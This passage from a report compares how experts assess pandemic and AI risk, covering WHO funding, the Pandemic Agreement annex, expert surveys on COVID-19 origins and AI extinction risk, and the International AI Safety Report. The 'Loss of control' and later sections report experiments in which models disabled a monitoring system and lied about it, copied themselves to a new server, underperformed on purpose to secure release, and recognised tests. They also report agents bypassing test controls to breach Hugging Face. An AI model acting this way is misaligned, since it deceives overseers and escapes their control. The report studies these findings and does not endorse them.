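Losing its largest donor has weakened the WHO's ability to make assessments. 林 reports that the WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and that 2,371 of the 9,401 people who worked there at the start of 2025 have left. China has become the largest payer of compulsory dues, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but seventeen months later 林 could find no record that China had paid any of it.

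The United States has also opposed other joint work on pandemics. In July 2025 it rejected the amended Regulations, arguing that their vague terms threatened its right to make its own health policy. Raw Story's *‘They are going to kill us’* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the United States was one of only three countries to vote against a UN declaration on preventing and preparing for pandemics. The World Socialist Web Site's *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026) reported that the director of the American CDC, Erica Schwartz, had objected to "divisive ideologies" in the text and to its treatment of drug patents and pathogen sharing. Both outlets are hostile to the Trump administration, but the objections they report concern sovereignty and property, which a better scientific assessment would not resolve.

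### The Pandemic Agreement

The other members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but it gives the organisation no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. The agreement is also unfinished, because governments left the hardest question to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". The annex would require countries to share dangerous viruses and their genetic sequences quickly, and would give them a claim on the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them.

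Indonesia raised the same demand in 2007, and COVID-19 made it more urgent. Scientists around the world agreed that the vaccines worked, but this did not persuade rich countries to share them. By early 2021, several had secured enough doses to vaccinate their populations twice. COVAX, the international scheme for distributing vaccines, aimed to buy two billion doses by the end of that year but had shipped 30 million by mid-March. Forty-one countries endorsed a pool for sharing patents and know-how, but it had received no contributions when the Independent Panel reported in May 2021.

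Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex, and the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival plans, one from African states and one from the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO and binding contracts with those who use the material. They differ on where to keep viruses and data, who may see them, and when a company owes something in return. In December 2025, more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts because they want the terms fixed in the annex itself. Under the alternative, the annex would set minimum requirements and the WHO would negotiate with each manufacturer later.

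*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates at the September 2026 session debated which pathogens count as having "pandemic potential" and whether to leave out influenza viruses. Influenza already has its own framework. The definition is partly a scientific question, but it also determines which samples a country must hand over and which products a company must share, so the delegates are bargaining over obligations even when they discuss virology.

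On 13 November 2026, negotiators repeated their commitment to finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). No country can sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex, and 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it enters into force.

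## Surveys of expert opinion on virology and AI risk

The disputes of 2020 were between the WHO and particular groups of scientists, so we can learn little from them about what most virologists thought. Surveys are a more direct measure of expert opinion, and researchers have conducted them on both the origin of COVID-19 and the risks of AI. Most experts on viruses and epidemics lean strongly towards one explanation of COVID-19's origin. AI researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it range from practically zero to more than half. Part of this difference arises because the virus experts were judging a past event, while the AI researchers were predicting the future.

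### Experts on the origin of COVID-19

*The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) reports an anonymous survey of experts on the politically charged question of whether COVID-19 began when an animal infected a person or when researchers had an accident. Of the 1,138 experts invited, 168 people in 47 countries gave usable answers, a response rate of 15%. They included 78 epidemiologists and 74 virologists.

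The experts' median estimate of the probability that the virus came naturally from animals was 90%, and the mean was 77%. The mean is lower because a minority gave much lower estimates. A quarter of the experts put the probability of a natural origin at 96% or more, but one in five put the probability of some other origin at 50% or more. On average, their estimate for a research accident was 21%. Virologists were somewhat more confident of a natural origin than epidemiologists (82% against 72%, on average), though the difference could be due to chance.

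The field's published statements are similar. *The harms of promoting the lab leak hypothesis* (2024), a review in the *Journal of Virology*, states that most of the evidence points to a natural origin. Fletcher and Anderson (2025) reported in *Animal Source Most Likely Origin of SARS-CoV2* that the WHO's expert group leaned the same way in June 2025 but called its findings inconclusive because China had not supplied data the group needed.

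Ackerman and colleagues left out scientists in countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates "not free", partly to protect them from retaliation. This excluded China, where the first patients were. Virologists also have a professional interest in the question of the pandemic's origin, since proof of a laboratory accident would bring tighter rules for their laboratories. Of the experts surveyed, 74% said they would change their views on how to prevent the first human infections if an accident were confirmed, compared with 46% if a natural origin were confirmed.

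People without that interest reached almost the same figure. The forecasting company Good Judgment recruits "superforecasters", who have exceptional records in predicting events a year or two ahead. More than 50 of them debated the question online from December 2023. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports their combined estimate of a natural origin as 74%.

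### What AI researchers said in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023. The survey went to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. Everyone answered a question about the long-run effect of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

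| What respondents estimated the chance of | Median | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second question, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the group asked about it should have given lower answers than the group asked about extinction from AI in general. Its answers were instead slightly higher, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

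Wording had larger effects on forecasts of timing. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is mostly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap between them shows that the respondents' probabilities are rough, even though they know a great deal about AI.

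Many respondents were also individually uncertain. About two thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

### A tournament that changed few minds

A long discussion should reduce the disagreement if it came only from unfamiliar arguments. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and extinction risk in general. All were volunteers, so there is no response rate. They made forecasts, exchanged written arguments in teams and could earn money for persuading others.

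Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

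The tournament's format may have been partly to blame. Participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) complained of hasty notes and replies that took more than a week. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute then had 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI risk, collaborate more closely. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute asked them to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They estimated that one of the best candidates they found would close only about 5% of the gap. The groups were much closer on a range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics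 gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what could happen this century.

Past accuracy might at least show whom to trust. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 tournament questions that had answers by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. One of these results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance.

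The experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, though the experts were further off on some, such as the cost of clean hydrogen. Accuracy was unrelated to how worried people were about extinction. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100 the way other laboratories could check the virologists' sequences in 2020.

### How a median can hide a split

Suppose a government appoints a panel of 21 people, each holding the view of one of the two groups in that collaboration. Eleven think the chance of catastrophe is 20% and ten think it is 0.12%, so the panel's median is 20%. If a sceptic replaces one of the worried members, the median drops to 0.12%, more than 160 times lower, even though the other 20 members are the same. The mean would fall only from 10.5% to 9.6%, but no member holds a view that matches either figure.

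A milder version of this happened in the 2023 survey. The median was 5% for AI in general and 10% for the question about control, but the share of respondents who answered 10% or higher was only four percentage points larger for the control question. Few people chose a number between 5% and 10%, so a small change in opinion, or in who replied, was enough to double the median. A minister told only that the median for AI in general was 5% would not know that nearly half of the experts had answered at least 10%.

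The median of 90% for a natural origin of COVID-19 also does not reflect the minority view. But the majority is large in this case, and removing a few experts from the sample would hardly change the median.

### What has changed since 2023

Forecasts of when AI will match people have moved much earlier. In surveys by Grace and colleagues, researchers in 2022 gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

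Estimates of extreme risk have moved much less. The median researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the average Metaculus forecast for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was also 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. These figures come from different groups answering different questions, so they can't establish a trend. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the large surveys, mentions in its *FAQ* another round in 2024 whose results were not yet available.

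The most ambitious newer effort is a panel that answers questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says the panel aims to map the views of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the public. Its median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after that survey closed.

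According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an earlier group's predictions about AI in 2025 were about right on test scores but too low on companies' revenue.

The panel's best-known result was first misreported. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI outdoing any human software engineer and finding new cures for cancer. The survey had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030, so an expert who was certain of rapid progress but expected most colleagues to deny it would have given a low number. The institute corrected its report after a reader pointed out the error.

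### A past event and a future one

COVID-19 began in the past, and evidence of how it began exists or once existed. No such evidence exists for an AI catastrophe in 2100, so it is fairer to compare what experts in each field expect to happen in the future.

In the COVID-19 survey, nine in ten of the experts thought the next pandemic would most likely come from animals. They could reason from many earlier pandemics and outbreaks, including SARS and MERS, whereas there is no precedent for AI more capable than humans overall.

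Nuclear war is a closer comparison for AI because neither has ever caused human extinction. In the 2022 tournament, nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. AI experts' estimate for AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The gap on AI was wider in percentage points, but the ratios were nearly the same, even though nuclear weapons have been studied for eighty years. Some of the disagreement about AI would therefore probably arise with any unprecedented disaster whose probability people tried to estimate.

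The fields also differ in what they take as settled. Virologists agree on the COVID-19 virus's genome and family, and they agree that its relatives have jumped from animals to people before. They disagree about one event, how this virus first infected people. AI researchers agree on how companies train today's systems, and they can rerun a test to check a score. But they have no accepted theory that predicts how a much more capable system would behave, which is the subject of their numerical estimates in the surveys.

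### Why the disagreement persists

Nobody can estimate the risk of a permanent loss of control over AI by counting past cases, the way insurers do for house fires, because there have been none. Smaller failures are now common enough to study, but researchers disagree about whether they are early signs of something worse or ordinary faults that engineers will fix.

Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened if they know how a machine might fail. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a reactor meltdown into smaller failures, such as a broken pump or an operator's mistake, estimated the probability of each, and combined them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts to ask how to do something similar for AI. They concluded that the method doesn't transfer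 easily, because it requires listing the possible failures in advance. A general-purpose system can do too many things in too many settings for anyone to make such a list.

They also found no agreement on what the best available method is, although the European Union's code of practice tells AI companies to use it. One proposal traces particular scenarios from a hazard to the harm, while another builds a network of linked probabilities and updates it as evidence comes in. Experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers to put in them.

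Such disputes can lead to very different estimates of overall risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things: that companies build AI more capable than people, that it pursues harmful aims, that tests fail to reveal this, and that people cannot stop it afterwards. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 24% overall, while someone who gives each step 20% gets 0.16%. The two groups in the 2022 tournament's successor were roughly this far apart, and people can differ this much even if they agree about the logic and about every existing system.

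The most and least worried participants in the tournament agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators, so expectations of future capability explain only part of their disagreement about AI risk. They differed more over whether to reason from the particular features of AI or from the history of earlier technologies and failed predictions of doom.

People can also accept the same laboratory result and disagree about what follows from it. In a pilot study, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI had matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times faster. A more accurate test would not settle a disagreement between someone who expects an explosion of new research and someone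 who expects shortages of computing power to hold it back.

### The case against extreme risk

Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, which underlies modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could endanger civilisation, while LeCun puts the chance of that below 0.01%.

Sceptics argue that it would be hard to kill everyone. They point out that humanity has survived plagues, ice ages and world wars, and that earlier predictions of its end have all been wrong. They add that people design AI and decide what it may control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that useful technologies take decades to spread through an economy, and that organisations hand over important decisions only after a system has proved reliable on less important ones. Dangerous faults should then appear while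 they are still small. On this view, a survey answer of 5% reflects the respondent's mood and is not a reliable estimate of the risk.

In a separate survey for the tournament, the way the question was asked changed college graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. Those who first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who answered in percentages.

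Those who fear extreme risk reply that no earlier technology could make plans and act on them, so humanity's past survival is a poor guide. They also doubt that harmless trials will reveal dangerous faults, because some AI systems can now tell when they are being tested and may behave better then. Companies already give AI more than minor responsibilities, such as supervising other AI. As for the graduates, AI Impacts notes that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that the AI researchers who have thought most about the subject give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other AI researchers.

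The sceptics are right that none of these percentages is a measurement, but that applies to LeCun's figure as much as to Hinton's. A government can't treat a risk as negligible merely because nobody can measure it. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% would mean about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

### Who counts as an expert

The median estimate depends heavily on who is surveyed. The questions below differ in wording, but not enough to explain medians ranging from below 1% to about 50%.

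| Group | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% from AI by 2100 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% from AI by 2100 |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | 5% from AI, with no deadline |
| Leading figures in work on existential risk, February 2026 | 25% from any cause by 2100 |
| Audience at an event on AI risk at Harvard | 40–60% from AI |

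The last figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes much of the difference to the audience having chosen to come. Experts also select themselves, though less visibly. About 42% of the experts in the tournament, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction from AI as a leading concern.

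AI Impacts took more care to avoid a biased sample. Its invitations did not mention risk, and it paid respondents. Only about one respondent in ten had a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than people, and those who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. Its funding came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work to reduce AI risk. AI Impacts responds that much of this money went to respondents, to reduce bias in the sample. That is a fair argument, but 85% of those invited did not take part.

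It is also unclear what kind of knowledge is relevant to judging AI risk. Someone who designs AI systems may know little about how armies or governments would use them. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to systems with very different goals. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

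Field's finding may mean that experts would worry more if they knew the arguments, or equally that people who find the arguments weak don't spend time learning the terms for them. The tournament is weak evidence for the second explanation, because four months of exposure to the arguments did not persuade the superforecasters.

### Where AI researchers agree

AI researchers agree more about what to study. In May 2026 the Singaporean government brought scientists together to update the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, first drawn up a year earlier. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and staff of government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. The steering committee included both Chinese and American scientists.

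The resulting document sorts research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are in use, and preparing society for failures. The organisers added the last area in 2026 because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. On loss of control, the contributors want tests that still work when a system recognises them, and clear limits on capabilities that would let AI escape oversight. They also make factual claims, for example that freely downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

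The document gives no agreed probability of catastrophe, and agreeing on a research agenda didn't require one. A person who thinks the chance of losing control is 20% and a person who thinks it is 0.1% can both want better tests, the first to prevent a disaster and the second to show that the fear is exaggerated. Companies also have a reason to sign, because customers who distrust AI agents don't buy them. Agreement on a research agenda is therefore weaker than agreement on the facts. This agreement also came from people who had accepted an invitation to a meeting about AI safety.

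The wider field shares some of these priorities. In the 2023 survey, 70% of researchers wanted society to give more priority to safety research. A 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, found that most respondents thought AI governance was failing and many feared that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

Bommasani thinks researchers could extend such agreement if NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, ran a regular process for finding it. He doesn't expect agreement on everything, and suggests using standard terms for degrees of uncertainty where researchers disagree, as the IPCC does. The process would probably work best for narrow questions about existing systems. Grace and colleagues found no majority view on the broader question of how fast AI should advance. When asked what speed would make them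 most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% of researchers chose slower progress, 27% the current speed, and 39% faster progress.

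## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report sets out what researchers can state jointly, whereas surveys collect their individual views. Its contributors range from Geoffrey Hinton, who fears a catastrophe, to sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They agree on a good deal about what current systems do, but not on how likely a catastrophe is.

### From Bletchley Park to Delhi

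In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the governments present agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Britain commissioned the report, and Yoshua Bengio chaired it. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) gave the next summit, in Seoul, a first account of the evidence. The British foreword pointed out how much researchers still disputed or did not know.

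The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The writers had finished on 5 December, and within weeks OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that made parts of the text look dated. Bengio added a note at the front saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had thought out of reach.

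In October and November 2025 the team published two shorter Key Updates, evidently because an annual report was too slow. The first covered new capabilities and the second covered managing risks. According to the press release for the second, the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of the International AI Safety Report on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in Delhi. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was about two months old at publication.

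### Who writes it and who checks it

About 30 people write the Safety Report. Specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a full draft to companies, civil society organisations, senior researchers who act as advisers, and an expert panel. For the second edition, 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a panel member. The writers adopt the comments they consider appropriate.

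The panel gives only technical feedback, and the chair and writers have "full discretion" over the content. Governments do not approve the text line by line, as they do with the IPCC's summaries, so no government can soften or block a sentence. The Safety Report recommends no policies. Britain provides part of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute, but Bengio wrote in the first edition that the British government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence.

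China nominated a panel member, and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing are senior advisers. The companies that reviewed the second edition include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the first edition, but the second lists no Chinese company as a reviewer.

More than 100 experts took part, but the report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor. In their conclusion, Bengio and colleagues describe "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings. This is their own judgement, and they cite no vote or poll to support it. Bommasani, who called the Safety Report the leading example of synthesis on AI, is one of its writers.

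### What the contributors agree on

The contributors agree on three core findings: AI capabilities are improving faster than many experts expected, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and methods of managing risk are improving but insufficient. A sceptic can accept all three because none includes an estimate of how large the risks are.

The Safety Report has no formal scale of confidence like the IPCC's, but its wording usually makes clear how sure the writers are.

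| Subject | Firm | Uncertain | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | AI matches or beats experts on many tests of relevant knowledge | How much this would help someone make a weapon | Whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary abilities | Whether misbehaviour in experiments is an early sign of something worse | Whether it is implausible or likely enough to need attention now |
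| Jobs | People have adopted AI quickly but unevenly | Whether falling employment among young workers in some occupations will spread | Whether new jobs will make up for those lost |

The forecasts are less useful. The International AI Safety Report says that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly level off, slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. This forecast rules out almost nothing, so hardly anyone could object to it.

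The International AI Safety Report gives as a reason for its uncertainty an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a government that relied on those scores would have missed the problem.

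### Biological weapons

The assessment of the risk from biological weapons has changed considerably since the interim report of May 2024. At that time, laboratory plans written by AI were no better than plans people could assemble from the internet. By January 2025, experts preferred plans written by OpenAI's o1 model to those written by people with relevant PhDs 72% of the time, and OpenAI had raised its estimate of the biological risk from "low" to "medium". In 2025 several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make a biological weapon.

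The second edition gives strong evidence that AI models have specialist knowledge of virology. In one study, the AI model o3 did better than 94% of specialists at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures. Researchers have also used AI to design a substantially modified virus from scratch, although it infects only bacteria. A survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

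Making a weapon also takes equipment, materials and practical skill. Researchers try to measure AI's contribution with "uplift" studies, in which some participants have AI and others have only the internet. Most early studies found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models. In a newer study by Anthropic, models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon.

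The International AI Safety Report called for larger studies, and one appeared the same month as its second edition. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, Hong and colleagues found that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because Anthropic's participants drew up plans, while Hong and colleagues' did physical work. Together, the results suggest that AI models, at least those of 2025, had lowered the barrier of knowledge more than the barrier of practical skill.

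Better evidence on whether AI can help people build biological weapons may come slowly. Testing this with a real weapon might break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so most researchers use harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify much of what they know. Virologists in 2020 could publish a genome for others to check, but experts on AI and biological weapons often can't publish their most informative results.

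### Loss of control

The second edition counts a situation as loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity, such as access to a power grid or permission to move money. The report says experts disagree about how all three will develop.

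Most of the evidence comes from experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of this. In at least one study, researchers showed a model code that they presented as its own, and the model copied it to a new server. Models have also scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when told that a high score would restrict their release.

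There was also substantial evidence on the other side. Agents lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. To spread copies of itself, a system would have to pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and agents could not do this reliably. The contributors agreed that systems at the time could not cause a loss of control but disagreed about whether future systems would.

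### How one judgement changed in a year

The two editions differ most clearly on whether an AI system can tell that it is being tested. The January 2025 edition said that a sufficiently capable AI might behave well only under observation, like a dog that stays off the sofa only when its owner is home. It called this a theoretical possibility and found that the evidence did not yet show much about how likely it was.

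A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that models regularly identified test questions as tests. They quoted some of the reasoning that o3 had generated during two evaluations. One passage included text about the task possibly being a test, and about whether to do badly on purpose so that o3's developers would release it. A model could identify a test and behave no differently. But AI progress has made assessment harder, because testers can no longer assume that a model that behaves well in a test will behave well elsewhere.

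The International AI Safety Report's account of expert opinion changed much less. The 2025 edition said some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability that still deserved attention because the stakes were so high. The 2026 edition mentioned only those who found it implausible and those who thought it likely enough to merit attention. This change may only reflect tighter editing. Both editions describe a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous".

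The forecasters in the 2022 tournament also kept their estimates of extreme risk after months of argument. New evidence seems to change experts' forecasts more slowly than it changes what they agree they have observed.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report says it aims to help governments with the evidence dilemma. The first edition warns that measures taken early might prove ineffective or unnecessary, and the second adds that they could do harm or become entrenched.

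The choice between acting and waiting is harder for AI than it was for the WHO in January 2020, when a false alarm would have done little harm and proof soon arrived. Restricting a useful technology can mean giving up large benefits, and conclusive evidence of a loss of control might not come until it happens.

Some of the missing evidence already exists, however, so governments can do more than wait. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma partly to gaps in science and partly to companies knowing things about their systems that outsiders do not, such as what data they used in training and what went wrong during development. More research might close the scientific gaps, but governments could obtain the companies' information by requiring them to disclose it.

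Another partial solution is to agree in advance on what evidence would justify action. Under an "if-then" commitment, a company promises to add specific safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a specified level of danger. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage such risks. If-then commitments let people who disagree about the future agree on what to do in each case. But they depend on tests, which are less reliable if a model can recognise that it is being tested.

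The UN Panel described almost the same dilemma in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, so this is not independent confirmation.

### What events have overtaken

Some of the second edition's findings were out of date within months. It found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, but could not yet operate on their own for long periods. By late 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The second edition reported that the length of tasks agents could complete had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. In July 2026 the UN Panel put the doubling time at four to seven months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and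 colleagues, 2026).

The section on cyberattacks is also dated. Its main example of AI's ability to find software flaws was a competition in which an agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities. Two months after publication, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and the flaws it had found. The second edition left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from such abilities, and this is still unresolved.

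The International AI Safety Report's evidence of attempts to evade oversight came mainly from laboratories, where the models usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. In 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. International Business Times UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026) reported in September that the UN Panel had linked the incident to concerns about oversight and a possible loss of control. The breach fell well short of the Safety Report's definition of loss of control, but it affected a real company, so laboratory experiments are no longer the only evidence of AI systems getting past their controls.

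### How governments responded

The United States declined to back the second edition, although an official from its Department of Commerce had sat on the panel for the first. The second edition otherwise lists the same countries as the first. Bengio has confirmed that the American government commented on drafts but declined to endorse the final version. Its reason is unclear. It may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments generally, since it had left the WHO a few days earlier. American scientists and companies still took part.

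Some evidence suggests that lawmakers have used the Safety Report. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion held among policy specialists on 23 July 2026 under a rule that kept speakers anonymous. Participants said that the Safety Report's three risk categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and influence how China tracks risks. According to the summary, the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, also draw partly on the Safety Report.

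These are second-hand accounts, and the three categories are natural enough that Chinese officials could have arrived at them on their own. If the participants are right, the Safety Report has given China and the largest American state some common terms for AI risks. Common terms make it easier for governments to compare incidents, even when they disagree about how serious the risks are.

### Objections

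Bengio chairs the Safety Report and has final responsibility for it, but he is not neutral. In July 2026 he warned, in a statement quoted by Xinhua, that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The report's section on loss of control includes AI that makes predictions without acting as an agent among its promising lines of research. LawZero, the non-profit organisation Bengio founded, takes the same approach.

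The Safety Report is nevertheless more cautious than its chair. It gives no probability of catastrophe and presents the sceptics' arguments that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Kapoor is one of its writers and Narayanan is an adviser. If Bengio's views have influenced the report, it was probably more through the choice of topics than through individual findings.

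The report's choice of topics is controversial. The second edition dropped several that the first had covered, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems. People already harmed by biased or intrusive AI may reasonably ask why possible future harms should come first. Bengio and colleagues reply that the evidence dilemma is worst where the least is known, and that the UN Panel covers the broader effects.

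This is a sensible division of labour, but it may make the Safety Report less useful to poorer countries. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called in his foreword for fair access to computing power and data. Before the UN's Global Dialogue, organisers asked governments, companies and others for their priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups chose safety.

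The Safety Report also depends heavily on evidence from the companies whose products it assesses. Its chart comparing AI with experts on tasks relevant to biological and chemical weapons uses only figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic produced the only uplift study that found AI helped substantially. A company may understate a danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it to advertise its model's capabilities.

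The International AI Safety Report marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk, and its first edition warned that economic incentives could bias companies' findings about their own systems. The report also draws on outside testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute. But it still lacks data that companies have not released, and its writers cannot compel them to release any. The WHO depended on the Chinese government for data in much the same way in January 2020.

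The remaining objection is that governments never formally accept the findings. Nominating a panel member commits a government to little, and a minister who dislikes a conclusion can dismiss it as the opinion of some professors. Bengio himself has said that the more consensus there is around the world, the better.

Formal approval would have drawbacks too, since it would take time and let every government bargain over the wording, as the IPCC's members do. The Safety Report came out on schedule despite the American refusal, but that refusal left the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, free to dispute any sentence in it.

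## The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN Panel has a stronger formal position than the Safety Report because the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, created it and appointed its members. But governments never agreed on how it should work, and the United States voted against the appointments.

### From an advisory body to a resolution

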